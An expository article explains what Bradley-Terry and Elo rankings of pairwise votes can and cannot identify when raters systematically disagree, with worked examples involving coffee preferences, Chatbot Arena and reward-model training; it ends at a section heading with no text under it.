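# What pairwise-vote rankings can identify when raters disagree systematically

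## The single-quality assumption in Bradley-Terry and Elo rankings

A pairwise-vote ranking orders options using only a record of which option won each two-way comparison. The record comes from games in chess, and from raters in a taste test or on a chatbot leaderboard. Raters are any people or programs that vote for the better of two options. The method suits subjects that have no standard measure of quality. Few people can score an answer from 0 to 100, and they would be unlikely to use the scale the same way, but most can pick the better of two answers. A statistical model then turns the votes into one score per option.

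The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual model for pairwise votes in 1952. Arpad Elo's chess ratings amount to the same model on another scale. AI developers use it to rank chatbots and to train reward models, which score a language model's responses during its training. Both uses assume that all raters judge the options by the same single quality. Some groups of raters want different things, which raises the question of what their votes can still establish.

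### Thurstone's observer and Thurstone's group

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) begins with one person who compares the same two things many times, such as two samples of handwriting, and does not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that each sample makes an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever makes the better impression each time. This inconsistency makes it possible to measure how far apart the typical values are. A sample that wins 99% of the time must have a typical value far above its rival's, while one that wins 55% of the time is only a little above. In the simplest version, Case V, all impressions fluctuate equally, and a sample that wins 76% of the time has a typical value one standard deviation of that fluctuation above the other's.

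Thurstone then extended the reasoning from one person judging many times to many people judging each pair once. The bell-shaped spread of impressions, which was part of how Thurstone defined the scale for a single observer, became an assumption about people when applied to a group. Thurstone thought it safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* soon applied Case V to a group of observers who each judged once, on a subject where such a split seems likely.

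### The Bradley-Terry formula and its likelihood

Bradley and Terry gave each option *i* a positive strength $\pi_i$ and set the chance that it beats option *j* at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}},\qquad u_i=\log \pi_i .$$

An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. In the second form, an option's score is the logarithm of its strength, and the probability of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with using the same formula for chess in 1929. Others rediscovered it from different starting points, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) surveys. The formula's curve differs slightly from Thurstone's, but Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in practice.

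To fit the model, one looks for the scores that would have made the observed votes most probable. That probability, the likelihood, is a product with one factor for each vote:

$$L(u)=\prod_{\text{votes}}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{\text{winner}}-u_{\text{loser}})}} .$$

If the number of meetings between each pair is fixed, the best-fitting scores depend only on each option's total number of wins, regardless of who cast the votes. These scores make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number.

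Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 votes. Version 2 won 205 of them, including 112 of its 140 comparisons with version 1. The fitted strengths of versions 1 to 4 are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Versions 3 and 4 were never compared with each other, but both were compared with versions 1 and 2, so the model can estimate that version 3 has a 62% chance of beating version 4. With a single score per item, the model also needs only 49 free numbers to describe all 1,225 pairs of fifty chatbots. In the taste test, the fitted win rates passed a test against the observed ones, and in Bradley's long experience of food and consumer testing, the model usually fit well.

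### Elo's update

Elo, a physics teacher and chess official, took up the rating problem for the United States Chess Federation in 1959. The system in Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, corrects a player's rating after each event:

$$R_{\text{new}}=R_{\text{old}}+K\,(W-W_e).$$

Here *W* is the actual score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw), $W_e$ is the score that the ratings led one to expect, and *K* sets how many points a game is worth. Elo gives a range for *K* from 10 to 32. Elo took expected scores from the normal curve. The statistician Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, uses the logistic form, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

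$$W_e=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{opponent}}-R_{\text{old}})/400}} .$$

Suppose a player rated 1500 meets a player rated 1600, with *K* = 32. The underdog's expected score is 0.36. If the underdog wins, they gain 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the favourite loses the same number. If the favourite wins, they take fewer than 12 points from the underdog. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means about 91%.

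This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the scores rescaled so that one unit of *u* equals about 174 Elo points. The correction $W-W_e$ is the slope of the log-likelihood for that one game, so each Elo update is a small step towards the Bradley-Terry fit. These updates give recent games more weight, which makes sense for players who improve and age.

### Three assumptions

Under either name, the fit rests on three assumptions.

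1. Each option has one score, and it is the same for every rater.
2. Given the scores, the votes are independent: the outcome of one is no help in predicting another.
3. The chance of winning follows from the difference between the two scores and from nothing else.

The third assumption is the easiest to check, because it forces odds to multiply. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. It also rules out cycles such as rock-paper-scissors. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that no set of scores can reproduce the win rates in such a cycle. The assumption also leaves out circumstances, though Berg found in about 2.1 million chess games that having the white pieces was worth about 35 points. Berg calls the model restrictive but finds its approximations fairly reasonable.

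The first two assumptions tend to fail together. If raters want different things, a rater's first vote helps predict their second, even when the scores are known exactly.

### The same likelihood in leaderboards and reward models

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a public site where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote. They chose pairwise votes because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across many people. The site first published Elo scores and then moved to Bradley-Terry scores, which they consider better for statistical estimation. They find the scores by minimising cross-entropy, the sum over votes of the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave to the actual outcome. For votes with a winner and a loser, this is the same as maximising the likelihood above. Because the site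 shows closely matched language models more often than others, they weight each vote to correct for the uneven choice of pairs. They also acknowledge that the Bradley-Terry formula may not hold, so they use standard errors that remain valid for the best-fitting scores even if it doesn't.

Reward models came to the formula by way of robotics-style tasks. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted a reward to people's choices between short clips of behaviour, assumed the Bradley-Terry form, and compared differences in reward to Elo points. With language models, the training loss for one vote is

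$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}},$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response that the rater preferred, *y′* the one the rater rejected, and *r* the reward model's score. Added up over all votes, this is minus the logarithm of the same likelihood. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as the canonical way to build a reward model, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches it.

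*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that a leaderboard needs only one score per chatbot, much like a league table of sports teams, whereas a reward model has to predict scores for responses that nobody has compared. In a reward model, *r* is therefore a function of the text, usually a neural network.

Neither formula includes a term for the rater. The 2017 work modeled human error as a constant chance of a mistaken choice, the same for every rater. Fang and colleagues reviewed many extensions of the model in September 2026 but left out effects that vary by rater, explaining that much of the statistical theory for them is still open.

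### Noise, disagreement and what the votes identify

Two offices might each have 100 people who choose daily between a dark and a mild coffee. In the first, everyone picks dark on 60% of days. In the second, 60 people always pick dark and 40 always pick mild. If each person votes once, dark wins by about 60 to 40 in both offices, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives it the same lead of about 70 Elo points. But a machine that served only dark coffee would be a minor nuisance to everyone in the first office, while 40 people in the second would never get the coffee they prefer.

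We can tell the two offices apart by having the same people vote again on another day. About 48 of the 100 people in the first office will change their answer, but nobody in the second will. Random variation in one rater's answers is noise, and it averages out as votes accumulate. Differences between raters that persist when the same raters vote again are systematic disagreement, which averaging more votes does not remove.

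Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper already included a case of systematic disagreement between raters. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each judged every pair of diets five times. The figures below show each diet's wins, out of 10 for each taster and out of 20 for both combined, as Bradley gives them.

| Diet | Taster 1 | Taster 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
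| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The pooled column looks close to a tie. A test for any difference between the diets, run on the pooled votes, gives a statistic of 1.08, well short of the roughly 6 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test for disagreement between the tasters gives 8.50. An analyst who saw only the pooled votes would have concluded that the diets hardly mattered, even though taster 1 put diet 1 far below the others and taster 2 put it first. With only thirty votes, the significance threshold is approximate.

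Bradley and Terry could run the second test because they knew which taster cast each vote and had many votes from each taster. Chatbot Arena had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited votes of the kind collected would determine it. Some quantities can go unidentified without harm, such as the general level of the scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no win chance, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note for reward models in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, so the votes identify only the differences between scores. Chiang and colleagues set the level by fixing one chatbot's score at zero.

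The two offices are a more serious case. If the votes are anonymous, so that nothing links several votes to the same rater, a 60 to 40 split on one pair fits both offices equally well, even with a million employees. With that many votes, the confidence interval around dark's lead would shrink almost to nothing, because it measures only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of votes.

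### Five things a reader may want from the votes

Suppose the second office adds a decaf. The 60 people who prefer dark coffee rank the three dark, mild, decaf, and the other 40 rank them mild, decaf, dark. Everyone always votes according to their ranking, and every pair comes up equally often.

| What a reader may want | Meaning | In this office |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled win rate of each pair | Share of all votes on the pair, whoever cast them | Dark beats mild 60%, dark beats decaf 60%, mild beats decaf 100% |
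| Ranking by Borda score | Order by average win rate against the opponents met | Mild 70%, dark 60%, decaf 20% |
| Ranking by average utility | Order by how much raters value each option, averaged over raters | Depends on how strongly people feel |
| Groups and their sizes | Whether distinct types of rater exist, and in what shares | Two, of 60 and 40 |
| Each group's own ranking | The order within each type | Dark, mild, decaf; and mild, decaf, dark |

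Votes identify the pooled win rate for every pair that raters see, without any model. Pooled win rates and Borda scores can favor different winners. Dark beats each rival head to head, but mild has the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to decaf. If decaf is removed, dark leads on both measures. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning implicitly follows the Borda count when the data omit something that affects the votes. Reward models can therefore be trained toward Borda scores without anyone choosing that target.

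Average utility needs more than the direction of the votes. Say the dark drinkers value dark, mild and decaf at 10, 9 and 0, while the others value them at 0, 10 and 8. Mild then averages 9.4 and dark 6. Change the values to 10, 2 and 0 for the first group and 8, 10 and 9 for the second, and dark averages 9.2 against 5.2 for mild. Every vote in the office stays the same. (Both sums also suppose that one person's 10 equals another's, which votes alone cannot show.)

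The answers of Thurstone's single observer gave some indication of how strong a preference was, because a person who is nearly indifferent answers inconsistently. Pooling votes from many raters obscures this, since a 60% win rate may mean that all of them slightly prefer the winner or that 60% of them firmly prefer it.

A mixture model can represent a population with several types of rater. Each type has its own scores, and the pooled win rate is the average of the types' win rates, weighted by their shares of the population. Fang and colleagues describe such mixtures as appealing in practice and notoriously hard to analyse. The fifth target is easy if the analyst knows who belongs to which group, because they can fit the Bradley-Terry model to each group separately, as Bradley did for the two tasters. Otherwise, the analyst has to recover the groups from the votes before ranking anything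 within them. The office could avoid the problem by buying two machines, but a chatbot company that trains one model for everybody has to settle on a single order.

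## Mathematical results on what a single fitted score measures

A Bradley-Terry fit returns one score per option whether or not raters agree. When groups of raters want different things, the scores have no shared quality to estimate, but they still converge as votes accumulate. The values they converge to depend on the pooled win rate of each pair and on the comparison design, which is the rule that decides which pairs raters see and how often. The results below assume unlimited votes, so the problems they describe are not caused by a shortage of data.

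### Why a mixture of Bradley-Terry raters breaks the formula

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a population can fail to follow the Bradley-Terry model even if every rater in it does. In the paper's example, half the raters score three options 1, 2 and 3, and the other half score them 1, 2 and 4. In the pooled votes, the second option beats the first at odds of 2.72 to 1, and the third beats the second at 4.15 to 1. Under a single Bradley-Terry model these odds would multiply, so the third would beat the first at 11.29 to 1, but the actual pooled odds are 11.00 to 1. The odds don't multiply because pooling averages the two groups' probabilities.

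The model predicts that the third option beats the first 91.9% of the time, close to the true figure of 91.7%. By a rough calculation, detecting this misfit at two standard errors would take about 150,000 votes on each pair. With only two options there is no misfit, because some difference in scores reproduces any win rate strictly between 0 and 100%.

Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition for pooled votes to fit the model. It must be possible to assign each option *i* a positive number *h(i)* so that, for every pair that raters see,

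$$\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)}=\frac{h(i)}{h(j)} .$$

These numbers play the role of Bradley and Terry's strengths. The condition concerns only the votes and assumes nothing about the people behind them.

Pukdee and colleagues also connect Bradley-Terry fit to how a dataset is made. Suppose the votes on one prompt are listed with winners in one column and losers in another. If the columns are independent, meaning that knowing the winner doesn't help in guessing the loser, the votes fit Bradley-Terry. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. The converse is weaker, because if the win rates fit the model, some dataset with independent columns has the same win rates, but the actual dataset may not have independent columns. The researchers suggest being wary when someone has produced the preferred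 response by editing the rejected one, since this makes the columns dependent. Votes with dependent columns can still fit the model, so the dependence is a warning sign and not proof of a misfit.

A good fit is not evidence that raters agree. If half the raters score three options 1, 2 and 3 and the other half score them 3, 2 and 1, the votes on every pair split 50 to 50. The Bradley-Terry model then fits the votes perfectly with three equal scores, even though the two halves rank the options in opposite orders.

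### The closest approximation

When the pooled votes don't fit, maximum likelihood finds the nearest set of win rates that a single score per option can produce. Write $p_{ij}$ for the pooled win rate of option *i* over option *j*, $q_{ij}$ for the win rate that the fitted scores imply, and $w_{ij}$ for the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit minimises

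$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right].$$

The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the fitted win rate equals the pooled one. The average loss on a pair is $-p_{ij}\log q_{ij}-(1-p_{ij})\log(1-q_{ij})$, which equals the bracket plus a term that does not involve the scores. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the weighted sum of brackets, in which errors on common pairs count more than errors on rare ones.

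The closest approximation can be far from the votes, as in the second coffee office, where 60 people rank the drinks dark, mild, decaf and the other 40 rank them mild, decaf, dark. Every pair comes up equally often.

| Pair | Pooled win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dark over mild | 60% | 42% |
| Dark over decaf | 60% | 78% |
| Mild over decaf | 100% | 82% |

The fit puts mild 53 Elo points above dark, although dark wins 60% of the comparisons between them. No set of scores could get all three pairs right, and this one comes closest overall.

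In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues confirmed that more votes would not solve the problem. They built two sets of win rates that have the same best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores. The first set fits the model exactly and the second does not. As the number of votes grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 for the first set and from 0.25 to 0.07 for the second. The average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second. The stability of the scores alone would not have revealed the poor fit.

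### Why the scores follow the Borda order

At the best fit, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each score is zero. Written out for option *i*, this first-order condition says that fitted wins equal observed wins:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,q_{ij}=\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ij} .$$

In the office, mild's fitted win rates of 58% and 82% have the same sum as its observed rates of 40% and 100%.

Now suppose that both options in every comparison come from independent draws, with probability *D(j)* of drawing option *j* each time. Every option then faces the same mix of opponents, and the condition becomes

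$$\sum_j D(j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}=\sum_j D(j)\,p_{ij} .$$

(If an option meets itself, that counts as half a win on both sides.) The right-hand side is the option's Borda score, its average win rate against the opponents it meets. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the fitted score $u_i$ for every option, so an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score. This step requires no assumption about raters, so it holds however much they disagree.

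In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this for uniformly random pairs and connected it to voting theory. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar earlier results that did not consider unrecorded differences between raters. Shirali and colleagues state the version with independent draws from any distribution. They prove it for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on votes without a separate reward model, and explain that similar reasoning applies to reward models.

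The derivation fails when options face different opponents. A top chatbot that is compared only with close rivals may win half its votes, while a weak one that is compared only with even weaker ones wins 70%. A Bradley-Terry fit can still rank the first above the second because it accounts for opponents' strength, but the raw average win rate ranks the second higher. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to designs that choose the two options in a comparison together. The closest-approximation result still applies to those designs, but it has no equally simple interpretation.

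### The comparison design as a hidden vote

If raters all share one set of Bradley-Terry scores, the comparison design affects only how quickly the fitted scores converge to them, but if raters differ systematically, the design also affects which values the fitted scores converge to.

In the office, mild leads dark by 53 Elo points when all three pairs come up equally often. If the dark-mild pair comes up twice as often as each of the others, the two drinks tie. At four times as often, dark leads by about 32 points. The raters' preferences are the same in all three cases. The scores change because the fit gives more weight to pairs that come up more often, so it matches the dark-mild votes more closely and has larger errors on the other pairs.

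Gölz and colleagues construct an opposite case with three options, A, B and C. C is popular and appears in most comparisons, while raters seldom compare A with B. Most people slightly prefer A to B, but a small minority strongly prefers B, so B wins more often against C than A does. The fit is less accurate on the rare pair and ranks B above A, even though A has the higher average utility.

They warn that Chatbot Arena's ranking is sensitive to which chatbots it pairs, especially since the site shows new and highly ranked ones more often. The weights that Chiang and colleagues put on each vote partly address this by making the fit behave roughly as if every pair came up equally often. Weighting cannot remove the ranking's dependence on which chatbots are on the list. In the office example, removing decaf is enough to put dark first.

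In a numerical example from Shirali and colleagues, a small change in the design is enough. Two equally large groups value three responses as follows.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average utility whatever raters are shown. Suppose each of the two places in a comparison goes to response 3 with probability 2%, and to responses 1 and 2 equally often otherwise. The fit then ranks response 2 first. If that probability rises to 4%, the fit ranks response 1 first, although the share of comparisons between two different responses that include response 3 has only gone from about 7.5% to 14%. Response 2 beats response 1 just 50.2% of the time, while response 1 beats response 3 57% of the time and response 2 does so 52% of the time. A few more comparisons with response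 3 are therefore enough to outweigh the tiny difference between the top two. The example relies on that near-tie, but near-ties are common at the top of a leaderboard.

The ranking of these responses also depends on how noisily people vote. When all three responses are equally common, response 1 leads. If every rater becomes half as sensitive to differences in value, response 2 leads, even though the table above does not change.

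### One pair, two populations

Average utility can part ways with the pooled votes even with two options and no design to speak of. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A by 1 logit and 30% prefer B by 4. A logit is one unit of Bradley-Terry score, or about 174 Elo points. The pooled chance that A wins a vote is

$$0.7\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}+0.3\times\frac{1}{1+e^{4}}=0.7\times 0.731+0.3\times 0.018=0.517 .$$

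A wins 51.7% of the votes. The fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds, $\log(0.517/0.483)\approx 0.069$ logits, which gives A a lead of about 12 Elo points. The average utility of A minus that of B is

$$0.7\times 1-0.3\times 4=-0.5 .$$

On average, then, raters value B more, by half a logit, or 87 Elo points. The minority's preference is four times as strong as the majority's, but preference can only raise a rater's chance of choosing their favourite from 50% towards 100%. The first logit raises it to 73%, and the next three together add only 25 percentage points.

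In a second population, every rater prefers A by 0.069 logits. A again wins 51.7% of the votes and leads by 12 Elo points. Its average utility is 0.069 logits higher than B's in this population, but half a logit lower in the first. As with the two coffee offices, if each rater votes only once, the two populations produce identical data however many votes are collected. Only repeated votes from the same raters could distinguish them.

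Shirali and colleagues give a more lopsided case, in which 90% of raters slightly prefer the second of two responses and 10% find it offensive. The second response wins 56% of votes but has the lower average utility.

These sums treat how consistently a person votes as a measure of how strongly they prefer an option. Someone who picks B 98 times in 100 is assigned a preference for B of about 4 logits. A decisive person with a mild preference may vote the same way, and the model would count that preference as strong. Measuring average utility in logits is therefore a modelling choice, because the votes can't be used to correct for decisiveness.

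Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous votes cannot generally reveal the ranking of two or more options by average utility. One of their arguments is to take any population, multiply its preferences by 100, shrink it to 1% of the total, and fill the other 99% with people who are indifferent. The average utilities stay the same, but the pooled votes on every pair are now within half a percentage point of 50-50, whichever option has the highest average. Larger multiples bring the votes arbitrarily close to 50-50, so no fixed number of votes is enough to recover the ranking.

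Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for raters who always choose what they value more. They also show that the fit can fail to order options by average utility even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average on every pair, so the problem can arise without a minority that feels strongly. The second set of values given earlier for the office is an example, with averages of 9.2 for dark, 5.2 for mild and 3.6 for decaf. The majority agrees with this order on all three pairs, yet the fit puts mild first.

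For raters of this kind, an option's Borda score amounts to its percentile among all the options, averaged over raters. If a rater's favourite becomes ten times as valuable to them, its percentile stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income US students pay for college. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few who need them.

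Whether average utility is the right target is debatable. Shirali and colleagues defend it because votes determine each rater's scores only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to all of one rater's scores would change no votes, but it could change the result of a rule that protects the worst-off rater. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the raters' scores avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues are less sure about average utility, noting that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A Borda ranking limits how much the intensity of any one rater's preferences can count, which some designers may want. They would still need to choose it knowingly and decide which opponents it averages over.

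### A winner that nobody strongly wants

Borda scores also favor compromise. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups who rate summaries by length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average utility, but when every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks medium summaries first. Groups A and C prefer medium to short summaries by 1 logit, and group B prefers short to medium by 3 logits. Their combined votes narrowly favor medium. Groups A and B swap roles in the comparison with long summaries, and medium again wins narrowly.

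The medium summary wins 50.3% of votes against each rival, so it leads by only about 2 Elo points. On a leaderboard this would look like a tie. Which summary leads matters more in training, because optimizing strongly enough for the highest score will favor medium summaries.

Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to get closer to real opinion. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with no stated leaning (7%), and used the share of each group that gave an answer to estimate how much that group valued it. They then used these estimates to calculate how pairwise votes between the answers would have gone.

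When every answer is equally common in the comparisons, the compromise answer "not too likely" has the highest Borda score, although it is only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" has the highest average utility and is the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with no leaning. Moving 20% of the sampling probability from some answers to others is enough to change the Borda winner.

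The survey example is weaker evidence than it may seem. Nobody in the survey compared pairs of answers, and it isn't obvious that people would want their answer about their own car-buying plans to win a vote. The calculation also treats the members of each of the three groups, such as Republicans, as identical people who answer at random in fixed proportions. Treating raters as identical causes the original problem, and the calculation repeats that assumption within each group. Shirali and colleagues also picked this question out of many.

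Their wider count, of 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, is more informative. Changing how often each answer appears could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. They also report that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility in most questions, and suggest that this is because the three groups often gave similar answers.

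### When the distortion is negligible

Near an even split, the Bradley-Terry curve is almost a straight line. A rater who prefers A by a small amount *x* chooses it with probability of about ½ + *x*/4. If every rater's preference is this small, the pooled win rate is about ½ plus a quarter of the average gap, so the votes measure average utility. Rescaling the utility gaps in the 70/30 population shows how large they can get before this approximation fails.

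| 70% prefer A by | 30% prefer B by | B's lead in average utility | A's share of votes | Fitted lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 logits | 1 logit | 0.125 logits (22 Elo) | 47.4% | B by 18 Elo |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 (43 Elo) | 47.1% | B by 20 Elo |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 (87 Elo) | 51.7% | A by 12 Elo |
| 2 | 8 | 1 (174 Elo) | 61.7% | A by 83 Elo |

In the first row, the fit gives the correct order and most of the gap. In the second, it gives the correct leader but less than half of the gap. From the third row on, it gives the wrong leader, and as preferences grow stronger, A's share of votes approaches the 70% that a simple head count would give.

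Gölz and colleagues make the idea precise by bounding the curve between two straight lines. One line has the curve's slope at an even split, and the other has the curve's average slope from there to the largest gap any rater could have. If no rater's gap exceeds 1 logit, every rater chooses each option with a probability between 27% and 73%, and the two slopes differ by only 8%. If the largest gap is 4 logits, they differ by a factor of about 2.1. Their worst-case bounds on the average utility a ranking can lose depend on the ratio of the two slopes.

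Shirali and colleagues approximate the error from the spread of preferences. Write $\bar\Delta$ for the average gap between two options, *V* for the variance of that gap across raters, and σ for the Bradley-Terry curve. Then

$$\text{pooled win rate}\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V .$$

The first term is what the win rate would be if everyone had the average preference. For the 70/30 population it is 37.8%, a clear win for B. The variance *V* is 5.25, so the second term adds 15.1 points, for a total of 52.9%. The true win rate is 51.7%, so A has a majority only because opinions vary and the curve bends. When raters nearly agree, *V* is small and so is the second term, even if their shared preference is strong.

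Large disagreements can also be harmless if they are balanced. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches average utility when raters' departures from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on its shape. The difference in utility that raters see between any two options is then distributed symmetrically around its average. The 70/30 population lacks this symmetry because its majority has a mild preference and its minority an intense one. The requirement that each option have the same distribution also fails when one option is divisive and another is merely acceptable to everybody, as with the long and medium summaries.

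The straight-line approximation is safe only when each rater's own gap is small, and a close result in the pooled votes does not guarantee that. In the 70/30 population, the fitted gap is 0.069 logits, but every rater's own gap is at least 1 logit in one direction or the other.

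## Mathematical results on what repeated votes, ties and longer rankings reveal

A close pooled vote can come from raters who barely care or from raters who disagree strongly, and collecting more anonymous votes doesn't show which. A site can learn more by asking the same person twice, adding a "no preference" button, or asking for a ranking of several options. Most of the results below assume an unlimited number of answers of the type being studied.

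### Anonymous forced choices

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study one pair of options at a time and assume very little about raters. Each rater has stable tastes. On any one occasion, the rater prefers A, prefers B, or has no preference, which includes being indifferent, refusing to choose, and feeling that the options can't be compared. A forced-choice interface accepts only A or B, and in the model, raters with no preference pick either one with equal probability.

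Score an answer of A as +1, B as −1 and no preference as 0. Three numbers then describe a population:

- μ, the average direction, is the mean answer over all raters.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance between raters' own mean answers.
- α is the share of answers that express no preference.

Option A wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the anonymous votes. Neither τ nor α appears in that expression, so the votes identify only μ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the same votes are compatible with every combination of τ and α that satisfies

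$$|\mu|+\alpha\le 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu^2+\alpha+\tau\le 1,$$

and with no others. A 50-50 split, where μ is zero, leaves the widest range. The table shows its three extreme cases, with the answers that each population would give to richer questions.

| Population | τ | α | Same rater repeats a forced choice | Answers "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater's preference changes at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
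| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

The two coffee offices, one with inconsistent drinkers and one with fixed camps, both split 60 to 40 between dark and mild. A third office could have 20 people who always pick dark and 80 who have no preference and toss a coin. Dark would again get about 60 votes out of 100.

For any two populations with the same μ, a test that uses only anonymous votes is wrong at least half the time about one of them. The two populations may call for different responses. If the disagreement is noise, averaging it out makes sense. If there are two camps, a developer may want to serve them separately, and if most people have no preference, the developer may need to ask a better question.

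Raters with no preference may not choose as evenly as a fair coin. Suppose half the raters have no preference but pick the longer answer 70% of the time, and the rest are evenly divided. The longer answer then wins 60% of the votes even though μ is zero. An analyst who doesn't know about this habit can no longer identify μ either. Showing the answers in random positions corrects for a habit of picking the one on the left, but not for a habit of picking the longer one.

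### A second vote from the same rater

If some raters answer the same question twice, the two answers identify persistent disagreement. Write $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ for one rater's two answers. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$\tau=\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=E[Y_1Y_2]-\mu^2 .$$

To see why, take a rater whose mean answer is *m*. If the two answers are independent once we know the rater, their product has mean *m*². Averaging over raters gives the mean of *m*², and subtracting μ² leaves the variance of *m*, which is τ. Equivalently, τ/2 is the rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer.

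In the office where everyone picks dark on 60% of days, two answers differ 48% of the time whether they come from one person or two, so τ is zero. In the office with fixed camps, answers from two randomly chosen people also differ 48% of the time, but nobody changes their own answer, so τ is 0.96.

The same test separates two populations from the previous section in which A wins 51.7% of votes. In one of them, 70% of raters prefer A by 1 logit and 30% prefer B by 4. The chance that a rater gives the same answer twice is

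$$0.7\,(0.731^2+0.269^2)+0.3\,(0.982^2+0.018^2)=0.714 .$$

In the other, every rater prefers A by 0.069 logits, and the chance that a rater's two answers match is 0.517² + 0.483², or 50%. By a rough calculation, asking 100 raters twice each would be enough to tell 71% from 50%, since the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

Saravanan and colleagues warn against reading persistent disagreement, which is a statistical quantity, as a difference in values. One group of raters may have understood the task as checking facts and another as judging style. Each group would then answer consistently, and clearer instructions might remove most of the disagreement.

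### An option to abstain

A "no preference" button identifies α directly, as the share of raters who press it. The average direction is then the share who choose A minus the share who choose B, without assuming that indifferent raters toss a coin. In the office where 80 people don't mind, the 60 to 40 result would become 20 votes for dark, none for mild and 80 abstentions.

The button doesn't separate the other two offices, because their answers would still be 60 to 40 with no abstentions. Telling them apart requires repeats. Saravanan and colleagues illustrated this with 360 simulated comparisons. A third had little persistent disagreement and few abstentions, a third had a lot of persistent disagreement, and a third had many abstentions. The pooled votes had the same distribution in every third, so a rule based on them alone did no better than guessing. Classifying all 360 reliably required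 both repeats, to identify the comparisons with persistent disagreement, and the button, to identify those with many abstentions.

A single button still doesn't distinguish people who find the options equally good from people who can't compare them, but separate buttons would. If raters vote twice and can abstain each time, their answers show whether abstaining is a stable habit and whether habitual abstainers lean towards one option. These conclusions assume that people press the button only when they have no preference. Someone with a slight preference might press it to save effort, and would then be recorded as having none.

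### How many repeats a ranking by average utility needs

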